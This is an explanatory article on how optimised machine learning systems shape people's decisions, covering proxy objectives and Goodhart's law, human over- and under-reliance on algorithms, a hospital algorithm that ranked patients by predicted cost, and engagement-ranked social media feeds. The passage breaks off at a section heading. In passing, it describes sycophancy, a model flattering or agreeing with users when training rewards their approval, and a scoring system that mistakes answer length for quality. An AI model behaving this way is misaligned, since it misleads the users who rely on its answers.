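# How optimised machine learning systems shape the decisions of the people they guide

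## How an optimised system's output reaches a decision

Machine learning is a way of building computer programs from examples. Developers choose a model, which is a mathematical form with many adjustable numbers, and run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers until the model does well on a chosen measure. Lenders, hospitals, courts and online platforms use such systems to score or rank people and things, and individuals ask chatbots about their health, money and relationships. In most of these uses, the system supplies a score, a ranking or an answer, and a person acts on it or ignores it. The person's decision depends on every step from the choice of measure to the moment of decision, including but not limited to the model's accuracy.

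In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), volunteers played the part of a business school admissions officer. They saw real data on past applicants and could use a statistical model that forecast how well each applicant would do. The model was simple by today's standards, but its recommendations reached a decision through much the same steps as a modern system's.

### From objective to decision

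Someone first has to choose an objective, the quantity that training makes as large or as small as possible. The school wants students who will succeed, but nobody can measure success directly, so the objective has to use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about. In the admissions task, the proxy was an index that gave equal weight to grades, the respect of fellow students in a survey, the prestige of the first employer, and promotions and raises two years after graduation. The model predicted where each applicant would rank among classmates on that index.

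Errors can enter before training, when a goal is turned into something measurable. If a degree's value is measured by promotions and raises, a graduate who spends two years caring for a parent will score badly, whatever the degree was worth to them. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, call this the specification problem and consider it unavoidable, because broad human goals resist exact mathematical statement. The problem is acute on online platforms because behaviour is so easy to record. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that clicks and views mostly capture fast, reactive responses, which are easier to predict than considered judgement. A platform that learns from them measures revealed preference (what a person's behaviour suggests they want) and may miss stated preference (what they say they want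 when asked). Lerman's article is a theoretical argument that draws on other people's experiments, so it is stronger on how this gap could arise than on how large it is.

Training adds errors of its own, even when the proxy is sound. The model's form may be too limited to express the best possible rule, the data are a finite and often lopsided sample, and the procedure usually stops before it finds the best values for the model's parameters. Maier and colleagues give the example of an image model that learned to associate insects with foliage and then failed on insects photographed against other backgrounds. An admissions model could similarly misjudge applicants from backgrounds that were rare in earlier classes. These sources of error are standard statistics, but Maier and colleagues use them to argue for a general limit on how far developers should optimise AI, which is a much larger claim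 and needs further assumptions.

Next, somebody decides how to show the result. Framing is how information is worded, placed or grouped. For example, the same forecast can be worded as "30th percentile" or "weaker than seven in ten classmates". A default is the option that takes effect, or that others expect, unless someone departs from it. If the admissions software moves every applicant below a cut-off into a rejection folder, rejection becomes the default, and an officer has to do extra work to admit one of them.

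Labels can also change how people value an output. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, describes a study in which listeners valued AI-generated music as highly as human-made music until they learned its origin. Their willingness to pay for it then fell sharply. Such a label goes beyond framing in the strict sense because it adds a fact, but the music itself stayed the same.

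The person's decision then becomes data. A school learns how its admitted students fared but nothing comparable about the applicants it rejected, so if a model wrongly marks down some group, the school will rarely see evidence of the mistake. Feedback is faster on a platform, where what the algorithm shows affects what people click, and the clicks train the next version. Lerman points to MusicLab, an experiment in which participants evaluated songs by unknown artists, ranked by earlier downloads. Most of the popularity went to a few songs, and a song's popularity varied widely between identical settings. Quality, as measured in a control group, predicted popularity poorly.

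### Goodhart's law

A proxy that tracks the goal well in old records may stop doing so once someone tries to optimise it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed this in monetary policy in 1975. The familiar wording comes from Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 article on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about artificial agents, lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. The mildest is imperfect correlation between the proxy and the goal. A basketball coach who picks players by height alone gets a tall team but misses some of the best players. Second, selecting strongly for the proxy can lead to extreme cases, unlike any in which the correlation was observed. Third, the proxy and the goal may share a cause, so that raising the proxy does nothing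 for the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates this with answer length. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a system that scores answers may learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Optimising for its scores then produces longer answers that are no better. Fourth, someone may deliberately game the proxy.

The amount of damage depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a very simple model, M = G + ξ, in which the measure M equals the true goal G plus a discrepancy ξ. When the discrepancies follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, Goodhart's law is very weak, and optimising the measure does little harm. When very large discrepancies are more common than very large values of the goal (ξ follows a power law with a thicker tail than G), the top scores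 come more from error than from merit, and among them a higher M goes with a lower G. Developers seldom know in advance which case applies.

### Following and rejecting the output

People over-rely on a system when they follow its output even though it is wrong, and under-rely on it when they reject correct output in favour of their own mistaken judgement. A well-known psychological tendency underlies each error.

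Automation bias is the tendency to favour suggestions from an automated system and to disregard contrary information, even when that information is correct. For example, a writer may accept a spell-checker's mistaken correction or overlook a misspelling because the checker did not mark it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, links over-reliance to a belief that the system is superior.

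Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use an algorithm where similar or worse human judgement would be acceptable. In the admissions task, some participants first watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw how each turned out. Others made their own forecasts, did both, or did neither. All then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a cash bonus. People's average error was 15 to 29% larger than the model's, yet participants who had seen the model perform, and therefore err, were less likely to choose it. Across the five studies, 610 of the 741 people who saw both human and model forecasts saw the model do better, and this group was still among the least likely to choose it. Dietvorst and colleagues compare this to drivers who dismiss their own bad choice of route but lose confidence in a GPS after one similar mistake.

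Later research does not support the claim that people generally dislike algorithms. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) summarises a meta-analysis of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. People tended to prefer AI when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise, they preferred a human. Irlenbusch likewise concludes that people rely on AI selectively. Whether a preference was mistaken depends on whether the human or the AI was right, which has to be checked case by case.

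### One hundred yes-or-no cases

Suppose a person and a system each judge the same 100 yes-or-no cases. The system is right on 80 and the person, working alone, on 70. Their errors are independent, so the person is equally likely to be wrong on a case whether the system is right or wrong. Both are then right on 0.8 × 0.7 × 100 = 56 cases, only the system is right on 24, only the person is right on 14, and both are wrong on 6.

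| | System right | System wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Person wrong | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

With only two possible answers, the person and the system agree on 62 cases: the 56 that both get right and the 6 that both get wrong. Choosing between them matters only in the other 38, where exactly one is right. A person who always follows the system gets 56 + 24 = 80 correct. One who follows it in a random half of the disagreements gets 56 + 12 + 7 = 75, which is the average of the two accuracies. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, derive the same average for a rule that ignores how confident each side is. An imaginary chooser who picks the right answer in every disagreement gets 56 + 24 + 14 = 94. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) calls this chooser an oracle router.

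How often a person follows the system is a poor predictor of where their result will fall between these figures. Suppose a person sides with the system in 24 of the 38 disagreements. If those are the 24 in which the system is right, the person makes 94 correct decisions. If they include all 14 in which it is wrong, the person makes 66, fewer than the 70 they would get right unaided. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that when a system is right two-thirds of the time and a person follows it two-thirds of the time, final accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%.

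A more accurate system raises the score a person gets by always following it, but it does not by itself produce the 94, and it makes it harder for the person to improve on the system. To beat the 80 that comes from always following, the person has to settle at least 25 of the 38 disagreements correctly, or about 66%. If the system's accuracy rises to 90 and the person's stays at 70, always following gives 90. There are then 34 disagreements, and the person is right in only 7 of them. Beating the system now takes 28 correct choices out of 34, or about 82%.

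Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, found a behavioural counterpart in seven clinical case studies, which they call the "dominance trap". When the algorithm has a large advantage, people can become less likely to correct its errors.

It was also generous to assume that the person's errors are independent of the system's. If the person is wrong on all 20 cases that the system gets wrong, and on 10 others, the system still scores 80 and the person 70, but always choosing the better of their two answers yields only 80. Assistance can make people's errors overlap more with the system's. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* notes that a person's overall accuracy may hold steady while their judgements move closer to the AI's, with more right answers where the AI is right and fewer where it is wrong.

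Guo and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies in which combinations of humans and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, and outperformed both in only about 30% of cases. The difficulty is largely in telling good advice from bad. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the loss from following advice too often or too seldom from the loss from failing to distinguish right advice from wrong. It applies the method to an earlier experiment in which people and AI were about equally accurate. Participants followed the AI more than was ideal, but this was not the main source of their losses, so urging them to trust AI more or less would have helped little.

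A more useful system does not guarantee a better result. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proves that the effect of showing someone an AI's output equals the most an ideal user could gain from it, minus a penalty for the way the person actually uses it. The penalty can exceed the gain, and people can misuse a more useful AI more badly than a less useful one.

To fill in such a table for real people, researchers usually ask them for an answer before and after showing them the system's output. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this method. Twenty also relied on novices, so the results may apply less well to doctors or judges.

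These calculations depend on knowing the right answer. In the admissions task, the right answer is defined by an index of grades, reputation and career progress. An officer who reached 94 by that standard could still admit the wrong class if the school cares about something the index leaves out. Whether a system optimises the right thing and whether people use its output well are separate questions that need different evidence. Answering the first requires comparing the proxy with an independent measure of what people need. To find out whether people use the output well, researchers need to compare decisions made with and without it, separating cases where the output was correct from cases where it was wrong. Social media feeds ranked by predicted engagement (recorded activity such as clicks and time spent) mainly raise the first question. So does sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter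 or agree with users beyond what the facts warrant, when training rewards users' approval. Experiments that deliberately show people wrong AI answers isolate the second question.

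## A hospital programme that ranked patients by predicted cost

Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses attention from dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help with coordinating treatment. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to find the patients who would benefit most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the most widely used of these algorithms at a large academic hospital. By industry estimates, such algorithms score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

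The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, objective and scores, and patients' later costs and medical records. Outsiders seldom get this much information about a commercial product. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015.

### Why cost stood in for need

Nobody can observe how much a patient would gain from the programme before they join it. Health systems therefore assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would gain the most, and the developers used cost as a proxy for need. The algorithm used one year of insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical spending in the following year. The claims data included diagnoses, procedures, medications and past costs, but not race.

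Predicting cost was a reasonable choice in several ways. Sicker patients need and receive more care on average, so cost and illness are highly correlated. Insurance claims record cost well, whereas no single measure captures a person's health. The programme existed partly to save money. Cost was also the industry's usual target. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost.

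But a patient's spending depends on receiving care as well as needing it. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients. The gap was $1,144 when the researchers compared patients with the same specific illnesses. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of cover cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, such as transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. They cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor. The gap was in the records before anyone optimised for cost, unlike many failures that people attribute to Goodhart's law.

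### Equal scores, unequal illness

The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment if their scores were above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who received background information and a prompt to consider enrolling them.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Laboratory tests and vital signs also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function.

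An audit of the algorithm's cost predictions would have found little wrong, because they were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients cost less than equally sick White patients, so even accurate cost predictions ranked them too low on need.

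To estimate how many places this affected, the researchers simulated a fairer ranking. They swapped the White patient just above a threshold with the Black patient just below it if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the two patients at the margin were equally sick. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the share of Black patients above it rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which isn't available when a real ranking is made, so the increase measures the size of the disparity and is not a forecast of what a better model would achieve.

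### Retraining on other targets

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. For each model, the table describes the highest-scoring 3% of patients held back from training.

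| Training target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Ranking patients by predicted chronic conditions instead of predicted total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. But that group accounted for about a quarter less of the hospital's spending, which matters if the programme's main purpose is to save money.

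The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million patients, and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the same inputs and training process but changed the target to an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

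A count of chronic conditions is arguably a proxy too, because it depends on diagnosis, and people with poor access to care are less likely to be diagnosed. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes measurement bias as inevitable and underdiagnosis as one of its sources in medical data. If doctors underdiagnose Black patients, the third model in the table would still rank them too low.

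However, some proxies are worse than others, and developers can compare them before choosing one. They can see which patients each target would select, then check the selection against evidence such as blood pressure readings. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) compared the same three targets and reports that 1,024 patient records, 3% of those available, were enough to identify the least biased one. Developers still have to decide what the programme is for. Avoidable cost, for example, might suit a programme that mainly aims to prevent emergencies.

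*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) offers a more formal check for cases where nobody can observe the true target. Developers list some acceptable proxies for the target and one thing the model should not predict, such as race. The model passes if it predicts every acceptable proxy better than the unacceptable one. In a university admissions example, a model passed the test for gender but not for race. The hospital algorithm might well have passed if its developers had listed cost as an acceptable proxy, because it predicted cost well even though cost was an incomplete proxy.

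### How far doctors corrected the ranking

The programme enrolled patients in 1.3% of the patient-years studied, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. To see what the doctors had contributed, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated filling the same number of places at each score level at random, and 18.3% of the patients enrolled this way were Black. They conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but the difference was not statistically significant in their own test (P = 0.83). If the same places had gone to the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level, 26.9% of those enrolled would have been Black.

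The final choices also did not favour sicker patients in general. The patients who enrolled had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions in the population, compared with 3.4% for the random draw and 6.4% for selection by predicted health.

These figures reflect more than the doctors' judgement, because enrolment also depended on administrative rules, such as those about which practice a patient attended and whether they lived in a nursing home. Doctors may also have had good reasons, not recorded in the data, to think that a less sick patient would benefit more. Even so, most of the error remained after the doctors' review. Patients below the 55th percentile gained little from that review, because the system did not prompt doctors to consider them.

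### Weighting errors by their importance

Developers choose the target, and they also choose how much each kind of error counts. Failing to detect pneumonia on a chest X-ray can be fatal, while a false alarm is usually an inconvenience. Suppose doctors judge a missed case to be 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Developers often build this ratio into the loss function, the formula that scores a model's predictions during training (lower is better), by multiplying the loss on pneumonia cases by 99. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a "utility-weighted" loss function can backfire.

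They separate two things that training has to accomplish. The model has to learn how likely pneumonia is, given the X-ray, and it has to choose an output that suits that likelihood. A standard loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Without weights, the output that minimises this loss is the true probability, q. With a weight of 99 on pneumonia, and only two possible answers, the best output becomes

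p = 99q / (99q + 1 − q).

This formula gives 50% when the true probability is 1%, so a system that reports pneumonia whenever its output exceeds 50% will do so whenever the true probability exceeds 1%. That is the right threshold, because at 1% the expected harm of a miss (0.01 × 99) equals the expected harm of a false alarm (0.99 × 1).

The problem arises during training. A true probability of 20% gives an output of 96.1%, and one of 80% gives 99.7%. Because these outputs are almost the same, learning to tell such patients apart reduces the loss only slightly. Training adjusts the model in whichever direction reduces the loss, so it has only a weak tendency to teach the model this distinction.

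Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 50% chance of pneumonia, and it could learn to recognise a feature that splits them into two halves with chances of 30% and 70%. Learning this feature reduces the group's average loss by 0.082 under the ordinary loss. For a fair comparison, Autor and colleagues scale the weighted loss so that a model that always outputs the overall rate of disease gets the same score under both losses. If that rate is 1%, the reduction under the scaled weighted loss is only 0.002. Multiplying the whole weighted loss by a larger number would not help, because developers would normally offset this by making each training adjustment smaller.

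Some of this lost learning does not affect decisions. A doctor using a 1% threshold would treat the 30% and 70% groups the same way. Weighting can also strengthen the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities, so the theory does not establish whether a given model will end up worse.

The remedy is to train the model without weights and apply the formula to its outputs afterwards. Autor and colleagues compared this method with weighted training on 91,324 chest X-rays, training each model five times. In the pneumonia task, adjusting afterwards gave an average weighted loss of 0.749, about 7% lower than the 0.805 from weighted training, even though the weighted model had been trained to minimise that loss. A score for the final classifications, which also gave pneumonia 99 times the weight, was about 6% higher with the adjustment, at 0.309 against 0.292.

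The benefit was smaller for other conditions. The weighted loss fell by 4.5% for an enlarged heart and by 1.4% for infiltration (a hazy area in the lung), but the classification score did not change for either. Earlier work by three of the same researchers, on models that only had to separate pneumonia from everything else, also found small effects. Without the adjustment, unweighted models did worse than weighted ones. No doctors took part in these experiments, so they do not show whether patients would receive better care.

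Adjusting afterwards also lets a hospital change the ratio to 20 to 1 by editing the formula, without retraining the model. But the method assumes that the training labels record the right thing. The hospital algorithm's labels recorded spending, and weighting errors differently, before or after training, would not have turned them into a measure of illness.

### Algorithms of this kind in 2025 and 2026

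The US health department's technology policy office, ASTP (2025), found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. TechTarget's *Hospital adoption of EHR integrated predictive AI spikes* reports from the same survey that 82% of hospitals evaluated such models for accuracy and 74% for bias. ASTP notes that fewer did so for all or most of their models.

An earlier survey, from 2023, asked whether hospitals had tested models on their own data. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health reports that 65% of the 2,425 hospitals surveyed used predictive models, and that 79% of those used them to identify high-risk outpatients, much as the 2019 algorithm did. Healthcare Dive reports that only 44% had tested their models locally for bias. These figures do not show how many models still predict cost, and a hospital could say it had evaluated a model when it had only checked how well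 the model predicted its own target.

California regulates the choice more directly. Its Welfare and Institutions Code requires risk algorithms for Medi-Cal, the state's health insurance programme for people on low incomes, to reduce racial and other biases. They must do this by considering how ill people are relative to the care they use, along with risk factors other than cost and past use. The state must also report the measures that its algorithm uses. *About RSST*, published by the state's Department of Health Care Services, describes a statewide algorithm that flags members who are not using services they probably need. In principle, this addresses the unmet need that the cost target missed, but the description is the department's own and does not show whether those members receive more care.

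*AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* (2026) revisits the 2019 case and argues that the hospital and developer should have audited predicted cost as a proxy before using it. It adds that enrolment could stay unequal even if places were offered fairly, because joining a programme depends on contact, trust and language. It therefore recommends regular reports that compare who enrols with who is ill.

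Analysts also increasingly ask language models to build predictive models, which can leave the choice of target to the AI. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, gave such tasks to 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic. One task used synthetic patient records from the 2019 study. The intended target was what each patient would cost without the care programme, since the programme may have lowered the costs of those who joined. Without guidance, none of the older models' 180 responses and 3 of the newer models' 150 used a method that estimates that cost. In 40% of the newer models' responses, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code did not address it.

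The success rate rose to 57% for the older models and 99% for the newer ones when the models were given a plain description of how the programme affects costs and how the hospital would use the predictions. The error would probably have been small on average in these records, because fewer than 1% involved enrolled patients. The task also specified cost as the outcome, so it did not test whether the models would have questioned that choice. Human analysts may not question it either. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts selected the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly instructed to favour.

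## Social media feeds ranked by predicted engagement

The hospital algorithm used cost as its target partly because insurance claims recorded it well. Social media platforms record engagement well, and they use it to decide which posts each person sees. A feed is the stream of posts that appears when someone opens an app such as Facebook, TikTok or X (called Twitter until July 2023). Feeds were originally chronological, with the newest posts from followed accounts at the top. Most large platforms now use an algorithm to select and order each user's posts, often including some from accounts the user does not follow.

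### How a feed scores posts

The algorithm predicts how the user would respond to each post it might show. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's algorithm in April 2023 predicted ten types of engagement, including sharing a post, replying to it, watching its video and lingering on it for at least two minutes. TikTok's algorithm reportedly predicted how long a user would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it.

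The platform then combines the predictions into one score and puts high-scoring posts near the top. A simple method is to multiply each predicted probability by a weight and add the results. Suppose a like has weight 1 and a reply has weight 20 (these numbers are invented). A friend's holiday photo with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply scores 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12. An infuriating political post with a 2% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.22. The political post ranks higher, even though the user is more than three times as likely to respond to the photo.

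The algorithm learns from how the user responds, so someone who argues with one political post will probably see more like it. Advertising gives platforms a commercial reason to rank by revealed preference, but this can mislead even a platform that only wants its users to be happy.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform that ranks its feed by predicted engagement to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping someone will take the bowl away.

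In the model, two decision-makers share control of each user. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current post. System 2 is reflective and considers whether the whole session is worth the time. After each post, the user scrolls on automatically if system 1 wants another. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to leave. System 2 also decides whether to open the app at all, knowing that system 1 will sometimes take over.

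A simplified example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the first post is worth 4 units to system 2, each later post is worth 0.5, and each post takes time worth 1 unit. Leaving after the first post would be best for system 2, but after every post there is a probability p that system 1 scrolls on. The average session is then 1/(1 − p) posts long.

| Probability of scrolling on | Average posts read | Value of posts | Cost in time | Net gain |
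|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 6/7 (about 0.86) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

People read two posts on the feed with a probability of 0.5 and five on the feed with a probability of 0.8. A platform that maximises engagement will therefore choose the second feed, even though it is worse for the user. The user will still open it, because a gain of 1 is better than nothing. Repeated use of a feed therefore does not show that it serves people as well as it could.

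If the probability rises above 6/7, the user expects to lose by opening the app and stops using it. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that when a platform can change only how tempting its posts are, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with no net gain. As the platform approaches that point, engagement rises steadily until the user quits "cold turkey".

The full model also allows system 2 to stay interested for more than one post. After each post, it remains interested with probability q. While it is interested, posts have an average value of v, and afterwards they are worth nothing to it. If each post costs W in time, a user who opens the app has an expected gain of

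(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

and reads, on average,

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

posts. In each formula, the part with q covers the posts that system 2 wants, and the part with p covers the scrolling after it has had enough. Raising either probability makes sessions longer. But raising q makes the user better off (as long as v is greater than W), while raising p makes them worse off, and session length alone does not reveal which has changed.

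Engagement can also be a good guide. Suppose the first post in the more tempting feed of the simplified example were worth 8 instead of 4. The five-post feed would then give a gain of 8 + (4 × 0.5) − 5 = 5, compared with 2.5 for the two-post feed. Maximising engagement would select the better feed, although the platform would see the same session lengths as before. Kleinberg and colleagues compare content that is both enjoyable and worthwhile to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling. They argue that the effects of features such as autoplay, which starts the next video automatically, also depend on the content.

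The model assumes users can accurately predict how much they will gain from a session. It also treats system 2's preferences as the user's real ones, which is disputable. Someone who says they want documentaries but watches comedies may be describing the person they would like to be. Still, the model explains why platforms need some evidence other than engagement to learn what users want.

### What people engage with and what they say they want

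In February 2023, Milli and colleagues used a browser extension to record the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 US users. They also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each user followed. Users then answered questions about all these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

Overall, users rated the algorithm's tweets only slightly higher than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations (SD, a unit based on how much answers vary). They rated its political tweets 0.18 SD lower than the chronological feed's political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the platform, so users' behaviour favoured the algorithm more clearly than their ratings did.

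The algorithm's political tweets were also angrier. Users judged that 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and that 46% expressed hostility towards the author's political opponents, compared with 38%. Reading the algorithm's tweets made users feel worse about their own political opponents, by 0.17 SD. However, tweets from users' opponents made up a larger share of political tweets in the algorithm's feed (16%) than in the chronological feed (11%).

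*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on replies. The researchers recruited 715 US users of X in September and October 2024 and surveyed them about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism. They compared each user's values with those expressed in posts from accounts the user followed and in the algorithmic "For You" feed. Posts from followed accounts generally matched users' values, but the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with them.

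Users often liked and shared posts they agreed with, and most engagement was not hostile. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that replies made up 6.8% of interactions and that people often replied to posts that clashed with their values. Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike* reports that X's algorithm gave replies much more weight than likes. Michael Bernstein, the study's senior author, argues in Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* that platforms mistake angry engagement for a desire for more of the same.

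The mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. The researchers found that Democrats objected more to the posts they replied to, but X may also have had more right-wing content for them to object to.

The study was observational, so the researchers did not test the effect of changing the weight on replies. X has apparently changed that weight since. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, told users that predicted replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", or posts that provoke anger. X had recently made predicted replies count 15 times as much when the post came from a friend. Bier said this reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude, but 404 Media's report gives no data to support the figure. If the figure is right, the study describes an algorithm that X has since changed, and a platform can remove much of this problem while still ranking by engagement.

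### Effects on beliefs and behaviour

An angrier feed does not necessarily make people angrier or change their opinions. William Brady and colleagues tested its effects on Bluesky, which lets outsiders build their own feeds, so the researchers knew exactly how each algorithm worked. This is rarely possible on X or Facebook. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes the experiment, which appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

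The researchers randomly assigned 2,000 US users to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another was chronological. The third, called "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of the small number of users who post the most extreme content.

Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives a lower figure, 57.3%, for political posts alone after the election. People with the engagement feed also thought users in their network were more hostile to political opponents. Surprisingly, they underestimated how acceptable others found toxic posts. Brady suggests they saw many people object to such posts and concluded that their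 network disapproved.

However, the engagement feed did not significantly change what people posted, liked or shared. Hardly anyone in the study interacted with toxic posts. Kellogg Insight attributes most activity around extreme content to small groups of users, whose engagement spreads it to everyone else. A feed can therefore show people a lot of content that they rarely engage with.

This result differs from that of *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning*, which reports four studies of a simulated platform with 7,295 participants. In those studies, engagement ranking led people to overestimate how often others posted moral and emotional political content, which made them intend to post more of it. The Bluesky experiment is better evidence about what users do because it measured behaviour on a real platform rather than intentions, although it covers only two months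 on a platform with a left-leaning user base.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, did find changes in political opinion. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned US users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks; 4,965 people completed the final survey. Some participants had previously used the algorithmic feed and others the chronological one, so the experiment could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

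The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between people who switched feeds and people who stayed on the feed they already used.

| Outcome | Switched algorithm on | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
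| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

The effects of switching the algorithm on were all statistically significant, but switching it off had no significant effects. More participants started on the algorithmic feed (3,759) than on the chronological one (1,206), so a small sample does not explain why switching the algorithm off had no significant effects. Neither switch affected party identification or affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other).

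Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain much of this asymmetry. The algorithm showed more posts from political activists than the chronological feed did, and 58% fewer from news organisations. Some users who switched it on began to follow conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not. Switching the algorithm off does not make people unfollow the accounts they found through it.

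This may reconcile the study with earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some users a chronological feed instead of the algorithmic one. These users saw different political content and engaged less, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change, according to results published in 2023. Related experiments that removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources also found no effect on attitudes.

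The Meta feed experiment tested only switching the algorithm off, and its result agrees with the half of the X experiment that did the same. If Meta's algorithm had influenced people's attitudes, it could have done so before the experiment began, partly through the accounts they chose to follow. Gauthier and colleagues also point to a 2018 experiment in which people stopped using Facebook altogether. This cut them off from the accounts they followed as well as the algorithm, and it reduced political polarisation.

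Nobody has shown that switching Meta's algorithm on would change people's attitudes. X may have a different effect because it is more political and its algorithm promoted conservative content. People who used X's chronological feed had also chosen it, so they may respond to the algorithm differently from other users. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but could not rule out differences in personality.

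The X experiment also does not show that optimising for engagement caused the shift, because it tested the whole algorithm, including any choices X made for other reasons. The Bluesky experiment isolates engagement ranking better, and its clearest effects were on what people saw and how they perceived others.

### Ranking posts by what users say they want

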